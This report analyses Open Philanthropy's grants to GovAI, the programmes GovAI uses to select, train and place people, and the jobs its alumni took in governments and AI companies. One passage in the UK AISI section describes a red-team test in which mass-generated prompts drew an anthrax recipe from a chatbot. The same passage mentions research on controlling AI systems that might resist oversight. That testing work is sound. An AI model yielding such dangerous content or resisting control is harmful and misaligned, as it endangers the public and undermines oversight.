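Karnofsky himself made much of the case for waiting. He thought transformative AI might well be more than a century away, in which case early work on its risks could easily be futile. He saw few grants ready to make, and AI companies and academics might do the work anyway. A foundation also can't spend the same money later on something better. At the end of 2016, in *Good Ventures and Giving Now vs. Later (2016 Update)*, Karnofsky (2016) returned to how good a grant must be before Open Philanthropy should recommend it. A funder that waited a few years could have learned more about AI and chosen among researchers with longer records.

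Karnofsky argued that fields grow slowly, so a funder has to begin long before the need is obvious. He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, and he considered twenty years urgent by a philanthropist's standards. He also thought philanthropists were unusually well placed to support groups for their leadership and mission, before those groups had immediate plans for impact.

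Another example with invented numbers shows how much a delay might matter. Suppose the decision that needs advice is equally likely to come in any of the next ten years, and an adviser takes three years to train. A funder who starts now will have an adviser ready for seven of those years, while one who waits five years will have an adviser ready for only two. Waiting is worthwhile only if it makes the adviser at least three and a half times as valuable, perhaps because the funder chooses a better trainee. That seems a lot to expect, although a funder who believed the decision was fifty years away would lose much less by waiting.

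Open Philanthropy partly funded researchers early and partly waited. It gave Dafoe's group comparatively little before 2021 and far more afterwards. It also limited the December 2021 field-building grant to two years, so it could stop if the results were poor. The argument for waiting would have been much stronger if Open Philanthropy had made a large commitment early.

### Should the money have gone to advocacy?

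People who wanted to push for policies early have a better case than those who would have waited. Rules are easiest to influence before governments settle them, and early rules can last. Muehlhauser found that the first laws and court decisions on bioethics still have an outsized effect. If funders spent those years training researchers, other people might write the rules before the researchers could influence them.

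Muehlhauser's history of American environmentalism is encouraging for campaigners. In 1965, 17% of people in a Gallup poll chose air and water pollution as a problem that deserved more government attention. By 1970, 53% did. Congress passed most of the country's main environmental laws in the 1960s and 1970s, and the Environmental Protection Agency opened in 1970. Foundations gave early money to almost every environmental group founded in those years, though Muehlhauser thinks ordinary supporters did more than large donors to make the movement grow.

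But the big environmental groups had almost no role in drafting or passing the National Environmental Policy Act, which became one of their most useful tools. Senator Henry Jackson came up with the law, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their major projects. The groups noticed only later that they could use it to sue agencies whose studies were missing or inadequate. They benefited because they had people who could read the law and go to court, which is at least as much an argument for funding experts as for funding campaigns.

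Campaigning early can also backfire. Muehlhauser describes how advocates of cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology (tiny machines that would build things atom by atom) sought popular attention before they had done much scientific work. Both groups were dismissive of the scientists closest to their subject, who then worked to keep them out. Muehlhauser is very unsure how much this held either field back, since both may simply depend on doubtful science. Karnofsky similarly feared that raising the alarm about AI could lead to inaccurate press coverage, premature regulation and hostility from AI researchers.

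The worked example can also indicate how confident a funder should be in a policy before it pays for a campaign instead of an adviser. The adviser is again worth 0.8, and the campaign is assumed to cost the same as the training:

| Chance that the campaign decides the policy | Confidence needed that the policy is right |
|---|---|
| 20% | More than 70% |
| 40% | More than 60% |
| 100% | More than 54% |

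A funder needs less confidence that a policy is good when a campaign for it is easier to win. This is the best argument for funding advocacy while rules are still open, when a campaign has fewer entrenched opponents and a better chance of success. But in 2020 Muehlhauser was unsure whether many policies would do good or harm, so his confidence in those was presumably close to 50%. Open Philanthropy was already funding advocacy for the few goals he did believe in, which was a sensible division given his view of the evidence.

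The same reasoning supports the later grants less strongly. Open Philanthropy committed most of its GovAI funding in 2024 and 2025, when governments were already writing AI rules and funders had had several more years to form opinions about them. A funder that favoured particular policies by then could no longer justify training people by its uncertainty about what to support. It would need evidence that GovAI chose people with good judgment, taught them something useful and helped them into jobs where they could use it.

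## How does GovAI select, train and place people?

Most people who pass through GovAI come on its Seasonal Fellowship, which gives newcomers to AI governance three months of paid, supervised work. A smaller group spend a year as Research Scholars. Some spend part of that year on secondment, working inside a government department or international body while GovAI still employs them. GovAI also runs a part-time course for American policy staff, and in summer 2026 it tried out a version of the fellowship for people who want jobs outside research.

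These are the terms GovAI advertised for its latest intakes:

| Route | Length | Pay | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal Fellowship, London | 12 weeks, full time | £12,000 | Anyone; GovAI can sponsor a visa |
| Seasonal Fellowship, Washington | 12 weeks, usually full time | $21,000 | People who already have the right to work in the US |
| Research Scholar | One year | £75,000–95,000 in London, $100,000–150,000 in Washington | Anyone; GovAI rarely sponsors US visas |
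| Policy Program | 12 weeks, about five hours a week | None, but free to attend | Staff of the US government and think tanks |

### Getting in

GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* describes three stages of selection for the London fellowship that starts in January 2027:

1. Candidates send a written application. GovAI then asks some of them to take an automated test of abstract reasoning, which lasts about 20 minutes.
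2. In August, those who get through do a work test at home, for which GovAI pays them.
3. In September, the remaining candidates have a remote interview and GovAI checks their references.

Candidates hear the result in October. For the previous summer's fellowship, work tests were in January, interviews in February and decisions in March, according to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*.

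GovAI requires no particular degree, though it expects the best candidates to have done graduate study, research or policy work. It looks for clear and even-handed writing, relevant expertise, judgement and "team fit". By judgement it means the ability to choose between research projects and see which are feasible, which is narrower than the ability to tell good policies from bad. But team fit includes intellectual honesty and comfort in expressing uncertainty, which also matter in an adviser.

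Team fit also includes a serious interest in devoting one's career to GovAI's mission. Someone who doubts that advanced AI will change much would struggle to show that interest. The shared assumptions that might weaken the bet therefore come partly from selection rather than training.

### How many apply, and how many get in?

The fellowship has roughly doubled or better in two of the last three years, but applications have grown much faster:

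| Year | Fellows | Applications | Fellows as a share of applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12 | Not given | Unknown |
| 2023 | 24 | 670 | 3.6% |
| 2024 | 36 | 9,700 | 0.4% |
| 2025 | 81, or 74 | 18,000 | 0.5%, or 0.4% |
| 2026 | About 100 planned | Not yet published | Unknown |

Early in 2025, GovAI also reported that applications had grown more than a hundredfold in three years, which implies that fewer than a hundred people applied around 2021.

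GovAI reports 81 fellows for 2025 in the account of its training programmes, but Garfinkel's opening note to the same report mentions 74 people in the "full-time" fellowship. The other seven may have been part-time, since the Washington fellowship can accept part-time fellows, but GovAI does not explain the difference. It used the higher figure to calculate its growth.

The percentages are rough acceptance rates, because a year's applications may not all be for that year's cohorts. People who start a winter fellowship in January applied the year before. If all 9,700 applications in 2024 had been for places in 2025, the rate would have been 0.8% rather than 0.4%. Some people probably also apply more than once. Still, under any reasonable matching of applications to cohorts, fewer than one application in a hundred has led to a place since 2024.

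Such a low rate does not prove that GovAI chooses well. Spending ten minutes on each of 18,000 applications would take 3,000 hours, more than a year and a half of one person's work. GovAI hired two hiring specialists in 2025 and was looking for a Head of Hiring in late 2026. Even so, a written application and a 20-minute test must eliminate most candidates before anyone sees a longer sample of their work.

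GovAI also had little systematic evidence about which candidates later did well. It completed its first comprehensive database of alumni careers only around the end of 2025, and plans to use the results to improve selection. Before then, it chose people mostly on its staff's impressions of who looked promising.

The number of fellows in 2026 is not yet public, because GovAI publishes each year's totals the following year. The programme seems to have expanded as planned. GovAI advertised summer fellowships in London and Washington, and later recruited a manager for two Washington cohorts a year, with about 20 fellows in each.

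### Twelve weeks of research

GovAI pairs each fellow with a supervisor from its staff or its wider network. Fellows spend the first two weeks exploring the field, then settle on a research proposal with their supervisor's help. That leaves ten weeks to produce something people in AI governance might read, such as a report, a journal article or an op-ed.

Fellows also attend weekly seminars, workshops on practical skills and question sessions with outside experts. They share unfinished work with each other for comments. Research managers help them decide what to write and for whom. The programme includes social events, and GovAI encourages fellows to discuss their next job with its staff and contacts.

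GovAI fellows may go on to another training programme. *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, includes a man who had worked at the British Foreign Office. During GovAI's Winter Fellowship, he studied how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on transformative AI, and he then became an IAPS fellow.

Growth has made GovAI more dependent on outside supervisors. In 2025 its research team had between 11 and 17 members, while its three cohorts averaged 27 fellows. It had already expanded its use of external supervisors in 2024, which it presented as a way to keep growing. Fellows with an outside supervisor get to know someone at another organisation, which might later hire them, but GovAI has less control over the quality of their supervision.

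Fellows' pay also gives a minimum for the cost of training, which is unpublished. A London fellow gets £1,000 a week and a Washington fellow gets $1,750. At these rates, paying 81 fellows would cost about $1.3 million to $1.7 million, depending on how many were in each city. That is around a fifth of GovAI's staff costs in 2025. The full cost must be a good deal higher, because this estimate leaves out supervisors, managers, travel and desks.

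The Washington version focuses on how the American political system makes AI policy. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* says the cohort will be bipartisan and invites promising undergraduates to apply. Government staff and think-tank researchers who already work in the city may be able to take part while keeping their jobs, with a prorated stipend.

### The Applied Track

By 2025 GovAI thought the field was short of non-researchers, including operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and people who deal with policymakers. It opened an Applied Track for them within the London fellowship in summer 2026, with the same pay and seminars.

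GovAI soon changed how Applied Track fellows get their projects. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* invited fellows to choose their own, spending two weeks deciding what to do, with advice from a mentor, and ten weeks doing it. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, fellows now work on projects that GovAI or its partners propose. Some projects in the first summer had already come from partners, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that studies and tests advanced AI, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank.

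The new arrangement lets a possible employer watch someone work for three months before offering a job. It probably also produces more useful projects, since somebody has asked for them, but it gives fellows less freedom to find work that nobody has thought of. The partners also include Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving (Open Philanthropy until November 2025), so some fellows work on projects from GovAI's own funders.

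GovAI has kept the track for both 2027 fellowships in London, which suggests it was satisfied with the trial. It has not yet published figures on what the first group did next.

### A year as a Research Scholar

Research Scholars have more time and freedom. They can write papers, advise officials, organise events or start an organisation. According to GovAI's *Research Scholar*, each scholar has a supervisor, whom they typically see every week or two, and a separate mentor. Candidates go through a written application, a reasoning test, at least one paid work test, two interviews and reference checks. GovAI has no educational requirements for the post, but it wants some familiarity with AI governance and a convincing account of how the year would help the candidate have a large impact.

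The top salary may have risen recently. A July 2026 job listing, GovAI's *Research Scholar* (2026), goes up to £103,500.

The programme has grown slowly. GovAI supported 14 Scholars in 2024 and 15 in 2025, and aimed for 18 to 20 in 2026. A Scholar's year can span two calendar years, so adding these figures would count some people twice. Scholars' contracts are not renewable, but they can apply for longer posts at GovAI. Three former Scholars became Research Fellows in 2025, and one of them, John Halstead, now leads the team that studies how people might use AI to cause harm.

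Because some Scholars used their year to start organisations, GovAI has created a separate post for this, the Entrepreneur-in-Residence. It comes with a year's salary and $150,000 of seed money from partner funders.

### Lending people to governments

GovAI used secondments before its recent growth. Anderljung, its Director of Policy and Research, was once seconded to the UK Cabinet Office. In 2023, GovAI seconded people to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In 2024, team members worked there and at UK AISI, and two others joined the strategic foresight unit of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body through which mostly rich countries compare and coordinate policies. Some secondments are part time. GovAI increased their number in both 2024 and 2025 but does not give a total.

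A secondment can get someone into government quickly. The department gets help without creating a permanent job, and the secondee learns how officials make decisions, which is hard to learn from a seminar. For a funder, secondments raise the chance that a trained adviser is in post when one is needed.

One drawback is that secondees have ties to both GovAI and the department hosting them. GovAI publishes research on policies that these departments are considering, and it advises them directly. Even an honest secondee may be more familiar with GovAI's arguments than with anyone else's. The department may also lose much of what the secondee has learned when the posting ends, unless it offers them a job.

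### Teaching people who already have the job

In the Policy Program, placement comes before training, the reverse of the usual order. GovAI first tried it in early 2023 as an eight-week course for current and future American policy staff. In 2025 it ran a twelve-week remote version, which 16 people completed.

For autumn 2026, GovAI (2026) restricted the course to executive and legislative staff, including interns and military personnel, and to people at think tanks. Applicants do not need to work on AI already. They answer six short biographical questions and two verbal reasoning questions, and record a video of about seven minutes explaining their interest. GovAI then interviews some of them for half an hour.

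Each week participants spend three hours on assigned reading or podcasts and two hours in an evening session, online or at GovAI's Washington office. The syllabus covers how companies develop AI, the chips and energy they need, AI's effects on economic growth and national security, and proposed laws. Participants who want to list the course on a CV must attend nine of the twelve sessions, write a short memo or op-ed and pass an oral exam.

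The course takes about 60 hours, perhaps an eighth of a full-time fellowship. But its students may already be writing briefings for a senator or an agency, so even a small improvement in their understanding could affect a decision soon. In 2025, 90% of those who answered a survey at the end said they would strongly recommend the course, though this doesn't show that they gave better advice afterwards.

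### One career

Lennart Heim went through almost the whole system. He came to GovAI on a Winter Fellowship with limited experience, stayed as a Research Scholar and then got a job there as a researcher. He left for RAND, a large American policy research organisation, and is presumably the unnamed former Scholar who GovAI says heads a major workstream there. All this took about two years.

Heim studied computing power and how governments might enforce rules by controlling the chips that AI depends on. He co-wrote what GovAI calls the first major report on the benefits and limits of this approach. Like the early bioethicists, he became an expert on his subject shortly before governments took a serious interest in it.

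GovAI calls him "in many ways an advertisement for our talent development efforts", so his case is probably not typical. He also came when cohorts were small. GovAI had 12 fellows in all of 2022, so its staff could presumably give a promising fellow more attention than they can now.

### What does the work?

GovAI gives its fellows teaching, paid time to write, a well-known name for their CVs and new contacts. Because fellows get all of these together, it is hard to tell which leads to jobs.

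In GovAI's own 2024 survey, alumni reported that the professional networks they had built through GovAI contributed a lot to their later careers. In earlier surveys, fellows valued both the contacts and the subject knowledge. These answers may understate the value of the training, because people easily remember an introduction that led to a job but may not notice that they have learned to reason better. The 2024 survey also cannot show how much selection mattered, because GovAI had selected everyone who answered.

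GovAI has acted on the finding by holding its first alumni reunion in 2025 and trying out a mentoring scheme for women entering the field. It also invites its network to recommend Research Scholars, and says such recommendations have always been among its best sources of strong candidates. This may be efficient, but it favours people who already know someone in the network.

Reputation could matter as much as contacts. An employer who knows that GovAI takes about one applicant in 200 may treat the fellowship as a screening test that GovAI has already run. In the extreme case, being selected could help fellows as much as completing the fellowship.

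Twelve weeks may be enough for a biologist or a lawyer who mainly needs to learn how AI policy works, but they are too short to turn a novice into an expert. Fellows also leave with a piece of writing that employers can judge. Heim had longer, and probably benefited more from the time to study a neglected subject than from any seminar.

Contacts and reputation probably help most in getting alumni hired, but teaching and time to write matter more to how useful alumni are once hired. Funders should therefore give teaching more weight than the alumni did in their answers.

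## Which governments hired its researchers, and to do what?

More of GovAI's former researchers seem to have gone to the British government than to any other. Jade Leung, who helped found GovAI, is chief technology officer of UK AISI and became the Prime Minister's AI adviser in August 2025. Other alumni have taken less prominent jobs at UK AISI or gone to work for the British technology department, the European Union's AI Office, the US Department of Commerce or the US Senate. GovAI has also lent staff to the OECD.

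The press covered Leung's appointment. For most of the others, GovAI gives an employer but no name, job title or start date. These are the public bodies that its annual reports list as destinations:

| Report for | Group | Public bodies |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 and early 2024 | Seasonal Fellows | UK AISI |
| 2023 and early 2024 | Secondees | Technology department |
| 2024 | Seasonal Fellows | Technology department, European AI Office, US Department of Commerce |
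| 2024 | Research Scholars | European AI Office |
| 2024 | Secondees | Technology department, UK AISI, OECD |
| 2025 | Seasonal Fellows | UK AISI |
| 2025 | Research Scholars | UK AISI |
| 2025 | Alumni, programme not given | US Senate |
| 2025 | Secondees | Technology department, OECD |

GovAI describes the jobs its 2024 fellows took, in governments and elsewhere, as "influential roles", but outsiders cannot check that judgement from its reports. This table does not show seniority, so a head of unit and an intern would look the same in it.

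### What UK AISI does

Rishi Sunak created the institute as Prime Minister. It began in April 2023 as a taskforce on frontier AI, got a leader that June, and became the AI Safety Institute in November, the month of the first global AI safety summit. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a briefing from about September 2024 by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes it as a "startup within government" with more than £100 million of initial funding. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

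The institute depends on agreements with companies because it is not a regulator and cannot order them to hand over a model or delay a release. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), it has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to evaluate their models.

The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times article from May 2026, describes one such test. Four of the institute's experts asked a chatbot in various ways how to make anthrax as a weapon, and it refused to answer. They then used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them a recipe. When the staff find a weakness like this, they tell the company, which tries to fix it and reports back. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos,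 a model that Anthropic had kept from the public because of its hacking ability.

In *Reflections on AISI*, the institute's departing chief scientist explains that the institute's methods depend on how far off a risk is. Companies already have safeguards against people using AI to make biological weapons, so the institute tries to break those safeguards. But when it began studying how to keep control of AI systems that might resist, no company had any safeguards, so the researchers had to simulate some and attack those. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring.

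Most of this work needs people who can attack and measure AI systems. GovAI mainly trains people to study rules and institutions, so few of its alumni are obvious recruits for the team that tests whether chatbots can be tricked. The exceptions include a doctoral student in machine learning and a mathematician with a degree in computational science, both of whom were GovAI Research Scholars in May 2024. Most alumni would be better suited to advising ministers or working out what evidence a company should provide about its models.

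### Jade Leung

Jade Leung helped found and lead GovAI as Head of Research and Partnerships, working from FHI, according to *Jade Leung*, a profile on GovAI's website. The profile gives no dates. *Jade Leung (engineer)*, an encyclopedia entry, dates her Oxford doctorate in politics and international relations to 2019. Tech.eu's *Former OpenAI policy adviser appointed UK Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025) says she worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2023, as a governance and policy adviser and as governance lead. Her time at GovAI therefore probably ended by 2021, when Open Philanthropy had given little more than $1 million specifically for the group.

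She left OpenAI for the British government in October 2023, shortly before the taskforce became the institute. She mainly leads work on evaluations there, developing tests of models' dangerous capabilities and security features.

Leung's career fits the early argument for funding people quite well. In her thesis, she asked who would govern AI and looked for answers in the politics of earlier technologies. Four years after she finished it, a government urgently wanted people who had thought about that question.

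Her years at OpenAI make it harder to say how much of this was due to GovAI. When the Centre for Future Generations praised the institute's early recruitment, it listed her as a hire from OpenAI and did not mention GovAI. Officials may have valued her experience inside a leading AI company at least as much as her research at Oxford. She also helped build GovAI and did not come through its Seasonal Fellowship. Her career therefore counts in favour of the early grants to Allan Dafoe's group, but it is little evidence that a three-month course for newcomers works.

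Keir Starmer, Sunak's successor, made Leung his AI adviser in August 2025. She was to divide her time between Downing Street and the institute, and report to both Starmer and the technology secretary (UK government, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*, 2025). She replaced Matt Clifford, who had left for personal reasons at the end of July (Markson, *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser*, 2025).

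Her official task as an adviser to the prime minister was to help Britain benefit from "transformative AI" and prepare for its effects. Holden Karnofsky had used the same term in 2016 to explain why Open Philanthropy cared about the subject, and the idea was speculative when the funding began. The government may have meant something looser by the term, and the wording alone does not show that GovAI's people brought it into Downing Street.

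It is unclear whether Leung still advises the Prime Minister. Starmer resigned in the summer of 2026, and Andy Burnham took over on 20 July. In October, EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026) relayed a Guardian report that Burnham was looking for an AI adviser to fill a gap in his policy unit. The adviser would prepare for AI's effects on jobs and advise him on frontier AI. That sounds like at least part of what Leung did for Starmer.

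In late November 2026, the *Team* page on GovAI's website still listed Leung in both her institute and Downing Street posts, but GovAI does not always keep that page up to date. It lists the board member Jeffrey Ding as an assistant professor, although GovAI's 2024 report already called him an associate professor. Leung probably remains at the institute, since she held that job before Starmer came to power, but it is much less certain that she still holds the Downing Street post.

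### What the secondees did

In 2023 the technology department was preparing the global summit while setting up the institute. GovAI wrote memos for British officials and lent the department some of its people. It describes these people as "implementation capacity", which suggests they helped officials carry out existing plans as well as offering new ideas.

Ben Clifford, a Research Scholar with a background in start-ups and sales, did this kind of practical work with the government on both the summit and the institute, though it is not clear whether he was on secondment. He also managed the project that produced an international scientific report on AI safety. Thirty countries took part, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired it.

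Others from GovAI have worked on the same series of reports. The ERA Fellowship, another training programme, credits Claire Dennis on its *Alumni outcomes* page with leading the report while she was a Research Scholar at GovAI. She and Clifford may have worked on different editions, or "led" may overstate a role managing the project under Bengio. Stephen Clare, a research manager at GovAI in 2024, is lead writer of the next edition. These people did work that governments wanted without necessarily holding government jobs, so a count of official posts could miss them.

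In 2022, Markus Anderljung went on secondment to the Cabinet Office, where he worked as a senior policy specialist. He was GovAI's deputy director before the secondment and led its policy team afterwards.

GovAI had two secondees in the OECD's foresight unit. It also worked with the OECD on a survey of experts about thresholds for advanced AI systems, the points at which risks become too great without further safeguards. The experts generally agreed that several groups should help set these thresholds. GovAI reports the survey and the secondments separately, so the secondees may not have worked on the survey.

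The best-documented collaboration at UK AISI was on safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Other industries where accidents can be disastrous already use them. Marie Davidsen Buhl, Gaurav Sett, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Anderljung wrote a paper on how AI companies could use them too, and what would have to happen before safety cases could inform important decisions.

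A second paper worked through one type of safety case, the cyber inability argument, in which a company argues that its model is safe to release because it is not good enough at hacking to increase the danger much. The company needs tests that would reveal the ability if the model had it, the kind of evidence that the institute's evaluators know how to produce. The argument stops working once a model becomes a capable hacker. It would have been hard to make for Claude Mythos, because the institute's own evaluation in April 2026 showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses.

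GovAI had people on secondment at the institute in 2024, the year this research began, but it does not say that they wrote these papers. The institute also had its own safety cases team. Its former chief scientist recalls that the team started shortly after he arrived and later split into several as the work broadened. So GovAI's researchers contributed to a subject the institute already took seriously.

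### The European AI Office

The AI Office in Brussels is part of the European Commission. It oversees how companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and has the power to enforce it. A former GovAI fellow there might help decide what a company must do, while one at UK AISI, which has no power to enforce a law, could only advise or persuade.

At least one Seasonal Fellow and one Research Scholar went to the European Union's AI Office in 2024. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the office still had neither a chief scientist nor a head for its AI safety unit more than 104 days after its launch. In such a new organisation, even a junior policy officer might have had unusual responsibility. But the office also promotes innovation and the adoption of AI, so GovAI's alumni may not have worked on safety at all.

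Other GovAI staff advised the Commission without joining it. Some gave opinions on the scope of the AI Act through the Commission's Joint Research Centre, and Anderljung was a vice-chair for the EU's Code of Practice on general-purpose AI.

### The American government

In 2024 GovAI reported that former fellows had gone to the US Department of Commerce. They may have joined the American AI Safety Institute, which was part of the department's standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or they may have worked elsewhere in the department. Commerce also handles export controls on advanced chips, and GovAI had given the department comments on those controls.

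In January 2024, GovAI joined a consortium that the standards agency had set up to support the institute. It also answered several of the agency's requests for information about managing AI risks. This work gave GovAI's researchers a way to share their views, but it did not give them jobs.

The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, the same year the British institute dropped "safety" from its name. The American institute stayed small, with $10 million for 2024–25 and about the same due in 2026. UK AISI has had £360 million (about $480 million) in government backing, but that seems to be a total over several years, so the yearly gap is smaller than these figures suggest.

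At least one person in GovAI's wider circle worked at the American institute. The ERA Fellowship lists Gabriel Mukobi there, still using the institute's old name. He wrote a paper with GovAI researchers on how society could adapt to advanced AI, but that does not make him a GovAI alumnus, and counting people like him would overstate GovAI's record.

In 2025 GovAI added the US Senate to its list of destinations. A Senate job could mean drafting a bill for a committee, advising a single senator or answering letters from voters. In 2023 the economist Anton Korinek, who leads GovAI's research on the economics of AI, gave evidence as an outside expert to a Senate forum on AI's effects on work. Someone on a senator's staff has less public standing than an outside expert but many more chances to influence a decision.

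### A small share of the staff

GovAI's reports imply that at least three programme alumni joined UK AISI: a fellow by early 2024, and another fellow and a Research Scholar in 2025. Leung brings the total to at least four. The New York Times put the institute's staff at roughly 100 in May 2026, so if all four worked there then, they made up about 4%. Each of the three mentions may refer to more than one person. If each covered three people, the total including Leung would be ten, or about 10%.

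A few former fellows must make up a far smaller share of the staff in larger bodies such as the Commerce Department, which also runs the American census and the national weather service. It matters more there whether they work in one of the small units that deal with AI.

The share of GovAI's alumni who enter government is also hard to estimate. GovAI estimates that about 60% have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after their fellowship. It hosted 72 fellows from 2022 to 2024, so if that rate applies to them, about 43 had such jobs. These include jobs at companies and think tanks, and GovAI has not published a breakdown. Its reports confirm only four former fellows in government by the end of 2024: one each at UK AISI, the technology department, the European AI Office and the Commerce Department. The true number could range from a handful to a few dozen.

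UK AISI recruited most of its staff from outside GovAI. The New York Times reported that it hired from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and that its staff included weapons inspectors, public health researchers and code breakers. Its early research leaders included the academics Yarin Gal and David Krueger, and its chief scientist came from DeepMind. Within 81 days of getting a leader, the taskforce had hired technical staff with more than 50 years of combined experience at leading AI companies, and it later tripled that figure.

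Leung's seniority is unusual. Most Seasonal Fellows are new to AI governance, so they probably start in junior or mid-level policy posts. Some may have started higher, because more mid- and late-career people were applying to the fellowship by 2024. UK AISI's technical leaders came mainly from companies and universities.

Some GovAI alumni also attended other programmes. Dennis was on the ERA Fellowship before she came to GovAI, so both programmes can count her later career as a success. The ERA Fellowship also lists an Alexander Davies at UK AISI, who is probably the Xander Davies who leads the team that tries to break models' safeguards. If so, ERA also trained the holder of one of the institute's more important technical posts.

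People also move from government to GovAI. Of the nine Research Scholars on its staff list in May 2024, three had worked for national governments. Dennis had been an American diplomat, Koessler had worked for the German government, and Oliver Ritchie had advised ministers at the British Treasury. If one of them returned to government, GovAI might have taught them about AI but would not have introduced them to public service.

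### When governments changed

Starmer's Labour Party defeated Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024. Starmer kept the institute that Sunak had created, and a year later he brought Leung into Downing Street.

The second change was more disruptive. The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* reports that Burnham dissolved the technology department and merged it into the business department, while the culture department took over online harms and digital transformation. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, adds that several AI policy functions were to move to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet.

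GovAI had been sending secondees to the technology department since 2023. The officials they worked with presumably moved with their work, so some of those relationships will have survived. But knowing how one department makes decisions is less useful once that department no longer exists. Even before it closed, its problems included low morale and constant restructuring, according to a former programme director at the Institute for Government quoted by Ball.

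The institute, by contrast, seems to have moved closer to the centre of government. It was still under the technology department in April 2026. By October the Cabinet Office was announcing the institute's plans with its Canadian counterpart, which included exploring staff exchanges (*UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*). In a letter dated 29 November, the AI Security Institute (2026) briefed Burnham on the growing risks from AI, and he had it published the next day. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the institute will publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting.

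Any GovAI alumni who stayed at the institute were therefore probably better placed to influence decisions at the end of 2026 than when they joined. Their jobs did not depend on one politician. A prime minister's adviser has more direct influence, but may lose it when the prime minister resigns. For a funder who wants a trained person in post whenever a decision comes, several ordinary jobs in a lasting institution may be worth more than a single job advising a prime minister.

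Less is known about the researchers who went to Washington. Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden in January 2025, soon after GovAI's fellows had arrived at the Commerce Department. GovAI's next report does not list Commerce among its new destinations, but this may only mean that nobody else went there. GovAI has not reported whether the earlier fellows stayed, moved to another agency or left government. The jobs of the alumni who went to the Senate in 2025 depend less on who is president, and are more likely to end when a senator loses an election or a party loses control of a committee.

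## Which AI developers hired its researchers, and does that compromise their work?

Google DeepMind has hired from GovAI more steadily than any other AI company, taking former Seasonal Fellows in every period that GovAI's last three annual reports cover. Fellows had also gone to OpenAI by early 2024 and to Anthropic in 2025, and at least one Research Scholar left for Microsoft that year. Others joined the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. As with the government jobs, GovAI gives no names or numbers.

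The clearest named cases are these:

| Person | Link to GovAI | Developer | Joined | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles Brundage | Early collaborator | OpenAI | 2018 | Left OpenAI in 2024 |
| Cullen O'Keefe | Early author, now affiliate | OpenAI | Before 2023 | Institute for Law & AI |
| Jade Leung | Co-founder | OpenAI | 2021 | UK AISI |
| Allan Dafoe | Founder | DeepMind | 2021 | Still there |
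| Anne le Roux | Head of Partnerships | Anthropic | Early 2023 | Joined as chief of staff to the president |
| Toby Shevlane | Affiliate | Google DeepMind | By May 2023 | Runs Mantic, a forecasting company |
| Emma Bluemke | Research Manager | Anthropic | About early 2024 | Joined to build new programmes |
| Joslyn Barnhart | Affiliate | Google DeepMind | By February 2025 | Still there |
| Claire Dennis | Research Scholar | Microsoft | After May 2024 | Works on AI governance |

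At least four of the nine joined a developer before 2023, so the movement into companies began before most governments took an interest in AI governance, and before GovAI had much of a training programme. Dennis is the only person in the table who clearly came through a training programme. Shevlane, O'Keefe and Barnhart appear on GovAI's website as affiliates, but affiliates need not have had a GovAI contract. Brundage's link is looser still. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, Dafoe named him among the people who had "gone through GovAI", but Brundage left for OpenAI in the year the centre opened.

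Le Roux and Bluemke, the two people who went to Anthropic, had not mainly done research. Le Roux helped set up the independent GovAI in 2021 and assess ideas for what it should work on. According to GovAI, Bluemke turned the fellowship from a four-person cohort with very little structure into a large, organised programme. So companies have hired people who ran the training as well as people who received it. A funder who pays for training can lose the people who run it this way, although GovAI's fellowship kept growing after Bluemke left.

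GovAI reported that one or more of its Scholars left for Microsoft in 2025, and Dennis was probably one of them. The ERA Fellowship confirms that she works on AI governance there.

Dafoe has stayed at Google DeepMind longest, and his title has changed several times. His profile on the website of CSER, a Cambridge research centre, lists an earlier post as head of DeepMind's Long-term Strategy and Governance Team. By early 2025 he was director of frontier safety and governance. In late November 2026 GovAI listed him as Senior Director of Frontier Strategy & Governance.

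### Those who left again

Four of the nine have since left the developers that hired them. Leung joined the British government, Shevlane co-founded Mantic, and O'Keefe became Director of Research at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank.

Brundage wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (2024) that he left because he found the company's limits on what he could publish too restrictive and wanted to be less biased. He argued that it is hard to be impartial about an organisation while working there every day, and that people are right to question policy ideas from an industry with money at stake. He had spent about six years at OpenAI, so his account is good evidence that working for a developer makes researchers less independent, even if they joined to make AI safer.

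### What a developer's policy team does

Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that his team did three kinds of work. "Frontier safety" meant studying which dangerous abilities new models might have, forecasting when those abilities would arrive and planning how to manage them. "Frontier governance" meant advising on norms, regulations and institutions. "Frontier planning" meant trying to anticipate new problems on the way to more powerful AI. The team was small and relied on others in the company, including engineers who worked on safety and policy staff who dealt with governments.

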